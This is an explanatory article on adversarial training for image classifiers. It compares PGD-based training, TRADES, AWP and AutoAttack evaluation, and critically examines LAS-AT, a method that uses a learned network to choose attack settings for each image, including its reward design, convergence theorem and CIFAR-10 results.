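# Adversarial training with learned attackers, and S2O: how they differ from PGD-based training

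## How PGD adversarial training works and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to raise the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its prediction is), and the model learns to label the altered image correctly. The standard method, PGD-AT, uses an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), whose settings researchers fix by hand before training begins. Several later methods use a trainable model for part of the attack. S2O is often listed with them, but it keeps the PGD attack and adds a penalty on the classifier's weights. Judging how much any of these methods improves on plain PGD-AT requires knowing how strong PGD-AT already is and how misleading a robustness score can be.

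### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong, even though it is near an image that the classifier labels correctly. "Near" here means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than a perturbation budget, written ε. Digital images store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the usual budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by at most 8 levels, which a viewer hardly notices. Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. With three colour values per pixel, an attacker can change 3,072 values in each image.

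Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective that later work kept:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x and y for an image and its label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, usually cross-entropy. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding, for one image and the current weights, the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If training drove the objective close to zero, almost no allowed perturbation could fool the model, whatever algorithm the attacker used. This guarantee depends on how well the inner search works, because the model isn't trained against the worst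 perturbation if the search misses it.

A training step solves the inner problem first, then treats the perturbed image as an ordinary training image and takes one gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem supports this order because it shows that the gradient at an inner maximizer gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximizer, but neither condition holds for deep networks attacked with PGD. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

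### The PGD attack, with one pixel worked by hand

The cheapest way to tackle the inner problem is a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, keeps only the sign of that response, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(t)},\, y)\Big)$$

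The clipping is the projection in the method's name. Whenever a step carries a value outside the budget, the clip puts it back on the boundary. A further clip keeps the altered pixel between 0 and 255. (The word "descent" is a matter of convention, since raising the loss amounts to descending on its negative.)

The attack has three settings: the budget ε, the step size α and the number of steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and 7 steps. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives 8, 2 and 10 as typical hand-picked values. In both cases, every image receives the same settings throughout training.

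Suppose a pixel has a value of 120, the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and the gradient for this pixel stays positive. In the first four steps, δ rises from 0 to 2, 4, 6 and then 8, which brings the pixel to 128. The fifth step would raise δ to 10, but clipping returns it to 8. Steps five to ten therefore leave this pixel unchanged unless the gradient's sign flips. This can happen because the gradient depends on all the input values together, and the other 3,071 have also been changing. If the sign turns negative at the seventh step and stays negative, δ falls to 6, 4, 2 and then 0 at the tenth.

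PGD in training usually starts at a random point inside the budget, which changes the number of steps needed to reach the boundary. Starting from −8 with a step size of 2, PGD reaches the upper boundary of +8 in eight steps if the gradient's sign stays positive. Seven steps end at +6, and ten are two more than needed. With a step size of 1, ten steps from −8 end at only +2. Changing either the step size or the number of steps may therefore have a large effect or none, depending on the other.

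### Why the search is approximate, and what it costs

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The loss has many separate peaks inside the budget, and a gradient method may stop at any of them. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A²*, noted that finding the true optimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Mądry and colleagues tested how much it matters where PGD stops by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The runs ended at different peaks, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

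Extra PGD steps lower a robust model's accuracy only slightly. Xu and colleagues attacked four publicly released robust models, and increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy by a further 0.65 to 1.5 percentage points. This provides a baseline for judging learned attackers, since a more thorough search of the same kind would lower a robust model's accuracy by perhaps only a point or so. A better attack might still make a larger difference during training, where the model adapts to it batch after batch, but the attack's strength against a finished model does not establish that.

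Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training with K steps should take roughly K + 1 times as long as standard training. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, timed this on CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer network, a Euclidean perturbation budget and two graphics processors. Standard training took 1.2 hours, training with one PGD step took 2.9 hours, and training with seven steps took 9.1 hours. They reported ratios of 2.3 and 7.4, close to the expected 2 and 8.

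Training with one attack step instead of several takes less computation, but it can leave the model vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to PGD. Later researchers recovered most of the lost robustness by adding a random starting point before the single step. In experiments by Goodwin and colleagues, the one-step model was still less robust than the seven-step model at larger perturbations. One-step training can also fail partway through, when the model stays accurate against one-step attacks but loses its accuracy against longer ones. This is called catastrophic overfitting.

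### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the tension between them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a specific attack with a specific budget. A common choice is PGD-20, which is PGD with 20 steps. A robust accuracy figure needs to name the attack, because a different attack with the same budget may succeed on images where that one failed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

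Training for robustness usually lowers clean accuracy. The wide residual network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after standard training and 87.3% after PGD-AT. The PGD-AT network's accuracy was 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under PGD-20.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a small example in which the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. They spread points evenly along a line from 0 to 1, cut the line into strips exactly as wide as the attack budget, and gave neighbouring strips opposite labels. A classifier that follows the strips makes no mistakes on clean points, but an attacker can fool it every time because every point is within reach of a strip with the other label. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere is wrong on half the points,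 with or without an attack. In this example, different classifiers achieve the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error.

Robust error equals natural error (the share of clean inputs that the model mislabels) plus boundary error (the share of inputs that the model labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary). Moving the boundary away from the data reduces boundary error, but it may also make the model mislabel clean inputs that it used to get right.

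The strips are an extreme case because the budget is as wide as the classes, and the example doesn't show that photographs of cats and trucks lie that close together. In practice, some of the loss of accuracy comes from limited capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD collapsed into predicting a single class, although the same networks learned well from clean images. A boundary that stays away from every training image has a more complicated shape, which a small network cannot represent.

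Zhang and colleagues turned their identity into a training loss, TRADES. In the form that most later papers use, it reads:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The cross-entropy term (CE) rewards the right label on the clean image. The other term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to penalize differences between the model's predictions for the clean image and its perturbed copy. The weight β balances the two terms, and a larger value increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. PGD-AT, by contrast, trains only on the perturbed copy. TRADES still uses PGD with fixed settings as its attack, but the attack tries to increase the KL term instead of the cross-entropy.

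### Robust overfitting, early stopping and AWP

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) cast doubt on TRADES's apparent advantage over PGD-AT by examining how accuracy changes during training. Ordinary image classifiers tend to keep improving on test images however long they train, but models trained with PGD-AT do not. In a replication on CIFAR-10, PGD-AT's robust test accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the model kept fitting its adversarial training examples better. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets, under both kinds of budget, and in TRADES.

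The remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) with the highest robust accuracy. With the same architecture and 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues used, early-stopped PGD-AT reached 57.7%, against the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, it fell to 49.4%. Choosing the checkpoint by its test score leaks information from the test set, so they also tried choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images, on a smaller network, and lost only 0.2 points. They also tested standard methods for reducing overfitting: penalties on the size of the weights, and two forms of data augmentation, cutout and mixup. None of these beat early stopping when used alone and trained to the end. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, brought a significant improvement.

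This sets a stronger baseline for every method that builds on PGD-AT. A new technique that beats the last checkpoint of PGD-AT by eight points on CIFAR-10 may do no better than PGD-AT with early stopping.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is one of the few additions that cleared the bar. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, began from the size of the gap: after 200 epochs, or passes through the data, a PGD-AT model classified 84% of its adversarial training images correctly but only 43% of adversarial test images. They observed that the gap widened as the loss became more sensitive to small changes in the weights. So they attacked the weights too:

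$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

For each batch, PGD first produces the perturbed images. One gradient step then moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch. This step changes each layer's weights by at most a fraction γ of their size (0.5% in the main runs). The algorithm computes the training gradient on this worsened model, updates the weights, and then subtracts the weight perturbation. This added about 8% to training time. Random weight perturbations of the same size had almost no effect, which suggests that the direction matters.

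On a small residual network, AWP raised the best PGD-20 accuracy from 52.79% to 55.39%, a gain that early stopping alone does not give. The gain was much larger at the last epoch, from 44.44% to 54.73%, because AWP also prevents most of the decline in robust accuracy late in training. Researchers still debate what causes that decline. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, traced ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting to a shared cause, which is that networks memorize particular training patterns too thoroughly.

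### Why a PGD score can flatter a model

PGD follows gradients, so it fails when the gradients are useless. A model can then seem robust because the attack does not find adversarial examples that exist within the budget, which is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. PGD-AT was among the defences that held up. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they concluded that it did not rely on gradient masking.

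Masking can arise unintentionally from the arithmetic of cross-entropy. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 3, its probability is about 95% and the gradient is nonzero. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the lead becomes 300 and the other class's probability drops to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. It is rounded to zero, the gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD no longer moves any pixel. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost all gradient entries were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough for ordinary PGD to give a lower and far more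 accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

One response is to have PGD maximize a different loss. The loss of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, abbreviated C&W or CW in result tables, is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the right class. It is positive exactly when the model errs, and its gradient does not shrink as the model grows confident. Mądry's experiments compute the C&W score by running PGD on this loss for 30 steps, and Wu's use 100 steps. Extreme rescaling of the logits can in principle defeat this attack too.

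AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for new defences, combines four attacks and has no settings for the evaluator to tune. Two of the attacks use a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The search begins with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. One attack runs this search on cross-entropy, and the other on a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. The other two attacks are FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack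 on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten points. By 2022 the public RobustBench leaderboard listed AutoAttack results for over 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of training methods by robustness. Wu and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same wide residual network and a perturbation budget of 8/255. One of them, MART, is a relative of TRADES that puts more weight on images the model gets wrong.

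| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | C&W (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.07 | 56.10 | 54.19 | 52.60 |
| PGD-AT with AWP | 85.57 | 58.14 | 55.96 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 56.33 | 54.20 | 53.08 |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.36 | 59.27 | 57.07 | 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 54.58 | 51.10 |
| MART with AWP | 84.43 | 60.68 | 56.37 | 54.23 |

MART scores more than two points higher than TRADES under PGD-20 but two points lower under AutoAttack, where it also falls below plain PGD-AT. Each score comes from the best checkpoint for that attack, so the scores in one row may come from different checkpoints, but that can hardly explain a swing of this size. The table also shows that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is not fixed, since adding AWP to TRADES raised both.

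MART's gap need not be gradient masking in the strict sense. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs:

- one-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- attacks without access to gradients beat attacks with it;
- an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

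On MART, a gradient-free attack called SPSA did slightly worse than PGD-20, so at least one familiar sign of gradient obfuscation is missing, yet PGD-20 still overstated MART's robustness by more than seven points. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs are not a conclusive test, because they do not cover every case. A model trained against an unusual attack, such as one from a learned attacker, may learn to defeat that attack in particular, and a gain of two points under PGD-20 is too small to rule this out. An AutoAttack score is much better evidence, although it is also an upper bound on robustness.

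### What each method changes

Each method below changes one part of PGD-AT. Several are also combined with TRADES or AWP, and a fair comparison for those versions is with TRADES or AWP alone. S2O trains on ordinary PGD examples instead of learning to generate perturbations, and it penalizes correlations among the weights, so it is closer to AWP than to any learned attacker.

| Method | Part of PGD-AT that it changes | Source of the training perturbation |
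|---|---|---|
| LAS-AT | Attack settings: budget, step size, number of steps | PGD, with settings that a network picks for each image |
| A2 | Individual attack steps | A sequence of operations and step sizes that a trainable attacker picks |
| L2L | The perturbation itself | A network that computes it from gradients |
| Generator networks | The perturbation itself | A network that produces varied perturbations for each image |
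| FGSM-SDI | Starting point of the attack | One gradient step from a learned start |
| S2O | Loss on the weights | PGD, unchanged |

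## LAS-AT: a network that chooses the attack settings for each image

LAS-AT (adversarial training with a learnable attack strategy) replaces PGD-AT's fixed budget, step size and number of steps with values that a second neural network picks for each image. Jia and colleagues designed it because one set of values is unlikely to suit every image, and because a classifier becomes harder to fool as training goes on.

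### How the strategy network controls PGD

LAS-AT trains two networks at once. The target network is the classifier that should become robust. The strategy network is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, to which Jia and colleagues added three output layers. One layer gives a probability for each budget from 3 to 15, another does so for each step size from 1 to 6, and the third for each number of steps from 3 to 15. For each image, the training program draws one value from each distribution, and the three values form the attack strategy. There are 13 × 6 × 13 = 1,014 possible strategies.

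PGD then computes the perturbation from the classifier's gradients as usual, but with the drawn settings instead of fixed ones. The strategy network only controls how far PGD can move each pixel value, how large its steps are, and how many steps it takes. These settings interact. With a budget of 15 and three steps of size 1, PGD moves each pixel value by at most 3 levels from its starting point, so most of the budget goes unused. With a budget of 3 and a step size of 6, every step lands on a boundary, so PGD never tests the values in between.

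The ranges above come from the paper. In the commands that Jia and colleagues published with their code, the ranges are slightly different and depend on the training method that LAS-AT extends. For CIFAR-10 they are:

| Version | Budget | Step size | Steps | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-PGD-AT | 3 to 15 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 14 | none |
| LAS-TRADES | 5 to 9 | 2 to 4 | 7 to 14 | TRADES weight β, 5 to 9 |
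| LAS-AWP | 7 to 15 | 2 to 5 | 8 to 16 | none |

In LAS-TRADES, the network also chooses β, which is part of the classifier's loss and not the attack, so a gain over plain TRADES cannot be attributed entirely to better attack settings.

### What counts as a good strategy

The full objective combines three terms:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p(a\mid x;\,\phi)}\big[L_1+2L_2+4L_3\big]\Big]$$

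In this formula, w is the classifier's weights, φ is the strategy network's weights, and a is the attack strategy drawn for image x. The sum in the inner brackets is the strategy network's reward. The classifier trains only on L₁.

L₁ is the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the perturbed image, so it is high when the attack works. A larger budget gives PGD more room, so a network rewarded only for L₁ would have a reason to drift towards the largest budget available. The other two terms measure whether the perturbed image is useful to train on. To compute them, the program makes a trial copy of the classifier and updates it once on the perturbed image:

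$$\hat w = w-\lambda\,\nabla_w L_1$$

It then attacks the trial copy with ordinary PGD (budget 8, step size 2, 10 steps) and measures the loss. L₂ is the negative of that loss, so it is higher when the update makes the classifier more robust. L₃ is the negative of the trial copy's loss on the clean image, so it rewards strategies that preserve clean accuracy. The choice of attack for scoring the trial copy has little effect on robustness. When Jia and colleagues used PGD-20, PGD-50 or C&W instead on a large network, AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 53.58% and 53.75%.

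With this reward, the attacker no longer solves PGD-AT's inner maximization. It may choose a budget almost twice the test budget or less than half of it. A damaging perturbation can still receive a low reward if training on it harms the classifier.

### Learning from a random draw with REINFORCE

Jia and colleagues trained the strategy network with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that needs only the reward of the drawn strategy and the probability the network gave that strategy. The usual method, gradient descent, requires a smooth path from the network's outputs to the reward. LAS-AT has no such path, because the strategy is drawn at random and because the number of PGD steps is a whole number, so the reward has no derivative between 7 steps and 8. (A2 avoids this problem by making its choice of attack steps differentiable.)

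The expected reward is the sum, over all strategies, of each strategy's probability times its reward R(a). For a given strategy, only the probability depends on φ. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of the expected reward is itself an average over random draws:

$$\nabla_{\phi}J=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p(a\mid x;\,\phi)}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_{\phi}\log p(a\mid x;\phi)\big]$$

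Suppose the strategy network can choose between only two strategies, A with a budget of 14 and B with a budget of 8. The losses below are invented for illustration.

| Strategy | Probability | Loss on the perturbed image | PGD loss after trial update | Clean loss after trial update | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 − 2(1.5) − 4(0.7) = −3.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 − 2(1.3) − 4(0.5) = −3.0 |

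Strategy A produces the more damaging image, but B has the higher reward because the classifier is in better shape after training on its image. The network computes the two probabilities from two logits. For A's logit, the gradient of log p is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 when the program draws A, and −0.4 when it draws B. The expected gradient on A's logit is therefore

$$0.4\times(-3.8)\times 0.6\;+\;0.6\times(-3.0)\times(-0.4)\;=\;-0.912+0.720\;=\;-0.192$$

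The gradient on B's logit is +0.192. Gradient ascent lowers A's logit and raises B's, as it should. If the logits moved by these amounts, B's probability would rise from 0.60 to about 0.69.

The gradient from a single draw is much noisier than the average. If the program draws A, the gradient on A's logit is −2.28, and if it draws B, the gradient is +1.2. Both are many times larger in magnitude than the average. Because the rewards are negative, drawing B also lowers B's own logit by 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2, so drawing the better strategy once makes it less likely. Only the average over many draws points the right way. A common remedy is to subtract the average reward, here −3.32, before multiplying. Drawing A then gives −0.288 on A's logit and drawing B gives −0.128, so both draws push in the right direction and the average is still −0.192. The update rule in Jia and colleagues' paper doesn't include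 this subtraction. It averages over the images in a batch, which reduces the noise less efficiently.

### How often the strategy network learns

Scoring a strategy is expensive because it requires a trial update and another 10-step attack. A setting called k determines how often this happens, but the paper contradicts itself about what k means. In the main text, Jia and colleagues wrote that the classifier updates once for every k updates of the strategy network. On that reading, a larger k would mean more work for the strategy network and longer training. Their own timings for a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 run the other way:

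| | PGD-AT | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 | k = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 261 | 1,378 | 432 | 418 | 365 | 333 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 82.56 | 82.88 | 82.38 | 82.00 | 82.30 | 82.10 |
| PGD-10 accuracy (%) | 53.15 | 53.71 | 53.89 | 53.53 | 54.29 | 53.85 |

In the supplement, Jia and colleagues state that the strategy network updates once after every k updates of the classifier, and they count attack steps on that basis. Each classifier update needs at most 15 attack steps, plus a 1/k share of the 10 steps used to score a strategy. With k = 40, this comes to at most 15.25 steps, 52.5% more than PGD-AT's 10. Measured training time rises by only about 40%, from 261 to 365 minutes, because many strategies use fewer than 15 steps. The commands published with the code don't specify k.

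With k = 40, the strategy network gets very little training. At 128 images per batch, 110 epochs of CIFAR-10 amount to about 43,000 classifier updates but only about 1,075 updates of the strategy network. With k = 1, the strategy network is also updated about 43,000 times, yet the classifier's PGD-10 accuracy is 0.58 points lower than with k = 40. Accuracy shows no trend as k grows. If the gain came mainly from what the strategy network learns, one would expect 40 times as many updates to improve accuracy at least somewhat, although too many might make training the two networks against each other unstable. Jia and colleagues also chose k = 40 because it scored best in this table of test accuracies, so its lead over the other values is partly the result of selection.

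### What the convergence theorem assumes

Jia and colleagues proved that LAS-AT converges, under conditions that its networks do not meet. The theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the objective over T training steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla L_0(w^t)\|_2^2\big]\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\,\Lambda}{T}}\;+\;\frac{5\,\delta\,L_{w\phi}^2}{\mu}$$

L₀ is the combined reward. The first term on the right accounts for the randomness of training and shrinks as training gets longer. It depends on the gradient noise σ, the gap Δ between the objective's starting and lowest values, and a smoothness constant Λ. The last term does not shrink. It depends on the error δ that remains in the inner maximization, how strongly the strategy network's weights affect the classifier's gradient (L_wφ), and the least curvature μ of the reward as a function of those weights.

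The proof's key assumption is that the reward is μ-strongly concave in φ. A strongly concave function has one peak and curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, so gradient ascent always leads to the same best point. A ResNet-18 cannot satisfy this in general, because swapping two of its internal channels, together with the weights attached to them, changes φ but not the outputs. A best setting of the weights therefore normally has many equally good copies. The bound also becomes useless as μ approaches zero.

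The algorithm departs from the theorem's assumptions in two more ways. The proof assumes that the strategy network stays close to its best response throughout training, but in practice the network updates once for every 40 classifier updates. The proof also assumes gradient steps on the combined reward, but the classifier trains on L₁ alone. Even if every assumption held, the theorem would guarantee only that the gradient becomes small. The evidence that LAS-AT produces a robust classifier, or a more robust one than PGD-AT, therefore has to come from experiments.

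### Accuracy on five datasets

Jia and colleagues added the strategy network to PGD-AT with early stopping, to TRADES and to AWP, and kept each method's own training settings for the classifier. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images the same size as CIFAR-10's, they used WideResNet-34-10 (WRN-34-10), a wide residual network with 34 layers. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, they used a smaller network, PreActResNet-18. The supplement adds GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, with a ResNet-18, and ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The test budget is 8/255 throughout.

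| Dataset | Base method | Clean accuracy (%), base → with LAS | AutoAttack accuracy (%), base → with LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 85.17 → 86.23 | 51.69 → 53.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.72 → 85.24 | 53.40 → 54.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 85.57 → 87.74 | 53.90 → 55.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 60.89 → 61.80 | 27.86 → 29.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 58.61 → 60.62 | 25.94 → 28.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 60.38 → 64.89 | 28.86 → 30.77 |
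| Tiny ImageNet | PGD-AT | 43.98 → 44.86 | 13.78 → 16.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 39.16 → 41.38 | 12.32 → 14.08 |
| Tiny ImageNet | AWP | 41.48 → 45.26 | 17.34 → 18.42 |
| GTSRB | PGD-AT | 90.49 → 92.27 | 60.80 → 62.64 |
| GTSRB | TRADES | 88.17 → 90.26 | 61.35 → 62.59 |
| GTSRB | AWP | 92.68 → 93.79 | 61.66 → 64.44 |
| ImageNet | PGD-AT | 47.86 → 48.03 | 15.23 → 16.56 |

AutoAttack accuracy rises in all thirteen comparisons, by 0.75 to 2.96 points, and clean accuracy falls in only one. This consistency is the best evidence for LAS-AT. Gradient masking is also unlikely to explain the gains, because they persist under AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD-20. On CIFAR-10, LAS-PGD-AT gains 1.41 points under PGD-20 and 1.89 under AutoAttack, while LAS-AWP gains 2.03 and 1.62.

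Each cell is a single figure, with no spread reported across repeated runs, so chance may account for part of the smaller gains. The improvement in clean accuracy also depends on the network. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, LAS-PGD-AT at k = 40 has slightly lower clean accuracy than PGD-AT (82.30% against 82.56%).

Jia and colleagues used the same ResNet-18 to test the terms of the reward one by one:

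| Reward | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ only | 81.83 | 53.88 | 49.06 |
| L₁ and L₂ | 81.54 | 53.98 | 49.34 |
| L₁ and L₃ | 81.90 | 53.89 | 49.20 |
| All three | 82.30 | 54.29 | 49.89 |

They concluded that L₂ mainly helps robustness and L₃ mainly helps clean accuracy. The differences agree with this in direction but are very small, with L₃ alone adding 0.07 points of clean accuracy. Under PGD-10, PGD-AT reaches 53.15% accuracy. The L₁-only version is 0.73 points higher and the full reward is 1.14 points higher, so nearly two-thirds of this gain comes without L₂ and L₃, the terms computed on the updated classifier.

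The 0.83-point gain in AutoAttack accuracy from adding both terms is probably also overstated, because Jia and colleagues tried nine combinations of weights for L₂ and L₃ and kept the one with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 49.89%. The other eight scored between 49.28% and 49.65%, or 0.2 to 0.6 points above L₁ alone. Every row of the ablation also has a working strategy network, so the comparison tests which terms the network should learn from, but not whether it needs to learn.

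### The hand-made schedules CAT, DART and FAT

Other researchers had varied the attack during training before LAS-AT, but with rules written by hand. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) starts with weak attacks and strengthens them in stages. Dynamic adversarial training (DART) measures how well the inner maximization has converged and uses that measure to decide when to demand more of the attack. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) trains on the mildest adversarial examples it can find instead of the worst. In the account of Jia and colleagues, all three use weak examples early and strong ones late, with one strategy for all images at each stage. They compared these schedules with a version of LAS-AT on a wide residual network:

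| Method | PGD-20 (%) | C&W (%) | FGSM (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-Madry-AT | 55.61 | 54.31 | 67.16 | 84.95 |
| FAT | 49.86 | 48.65 | 65.94 | 87.97 |
| DART | 48.70 | 47.27 | 63.53 | 85.03 |
| CAT | 46.06 | 42.28 | 57.17 | 77.43 |
| Madry-AT | 45.80 | 46.80 | 56.10 | 87.30 |

Most of LAS-AT's apparent gain of almost ten points over PGD-AT under PGD-20 comes from the choice of baseline. In the table's caption, Jia and colleagues attribute its results to the FAT paper, and the Madry-AT row repeats the 87.3% and 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. The main CIFAR-10 comparison instead uses PGD-AT with early stopping, which reaches 55.08% under PGD-20 and 53.91% under C&W. LAS-Madry-AT is only about half a point better.

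The 55.61% is still informative because it comes from the last of 200 epochs, without early stopping. PGD-AT usually loses much of its robustness by then. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), a paper on the causes of robust overfitting, the accuracy of a PGD-AT-trained WRN-34-10 under PGD-20 falls from 56.62% at the best checkpoint to 48.54% at the last. The two papers' training setups may differ, but the comparison suggests that LAS-AT prevents most of the late decline and does little to raise peak robustness.

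The hand-made schedules are also weak baselines. In Jia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, FAT reaches 47.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than four points below plain PGD-AT. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* cites later work in which schedules that build up to the standard budget, including CAT and DART, barely improved accuracy under AutoAttack. LAS-AT differs from these schedules both in learning its settings and in using budgets beyond the standard 8/255, so outperforming CAT, DART and FAT does not show which difference matters.

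### Does learning help, or just the wider range of budgets?

Jia and colleagues recorded the budgets that the strategy network chose during training. At first the budgets covered the whole range from 3 to 15, but by the late stages a few large values dominated. Budgets for three randomly chosen images also grew over time. Jia and colleagues interpreted this as a curriculum that the network had learned by itself, strengthening the attack as the classifier improved. The pattern also has a simpler explanation. An untrained network gives similar probabilities to all its options, and L₁ rewards large budgets more at every stage of training, so the budgets would drift from varied to large even if the network's choices did not depend on the classifier's progress.

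Whatever its cause, the drift exposes LAS-AT's classifier to attacks well beyond the test budget of 8 late in training, while the PGD-AT baseline never trains on such attacks. The budget also matters more than the number or size of the steps. When Jia and colleagues varied each setting of PGD-AT separately, training with more than 10 steps, or with steps larger than 2, changed robustness only slightly.

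The LAS-AT paper also tested fixing the budget at a high value. With AWP on a ResNet-18, raising the training budget from 8 to 15 lowered clean accuracy from 80.72% to 66.73% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.44% to 47.03%. Keeping the budget at 8 but taking 15 steps instead of 10 gave 80.13% and 49.62%. LAS-AWP reached 83.03% and 50.77%, so neither change alone reproduces its result. But 15 is the top of the budget range, while LAS-AT mixes budgets and reaches the large ones late. The test did not include a fixed budget of 10 or 12, or one that rises on a schedule.

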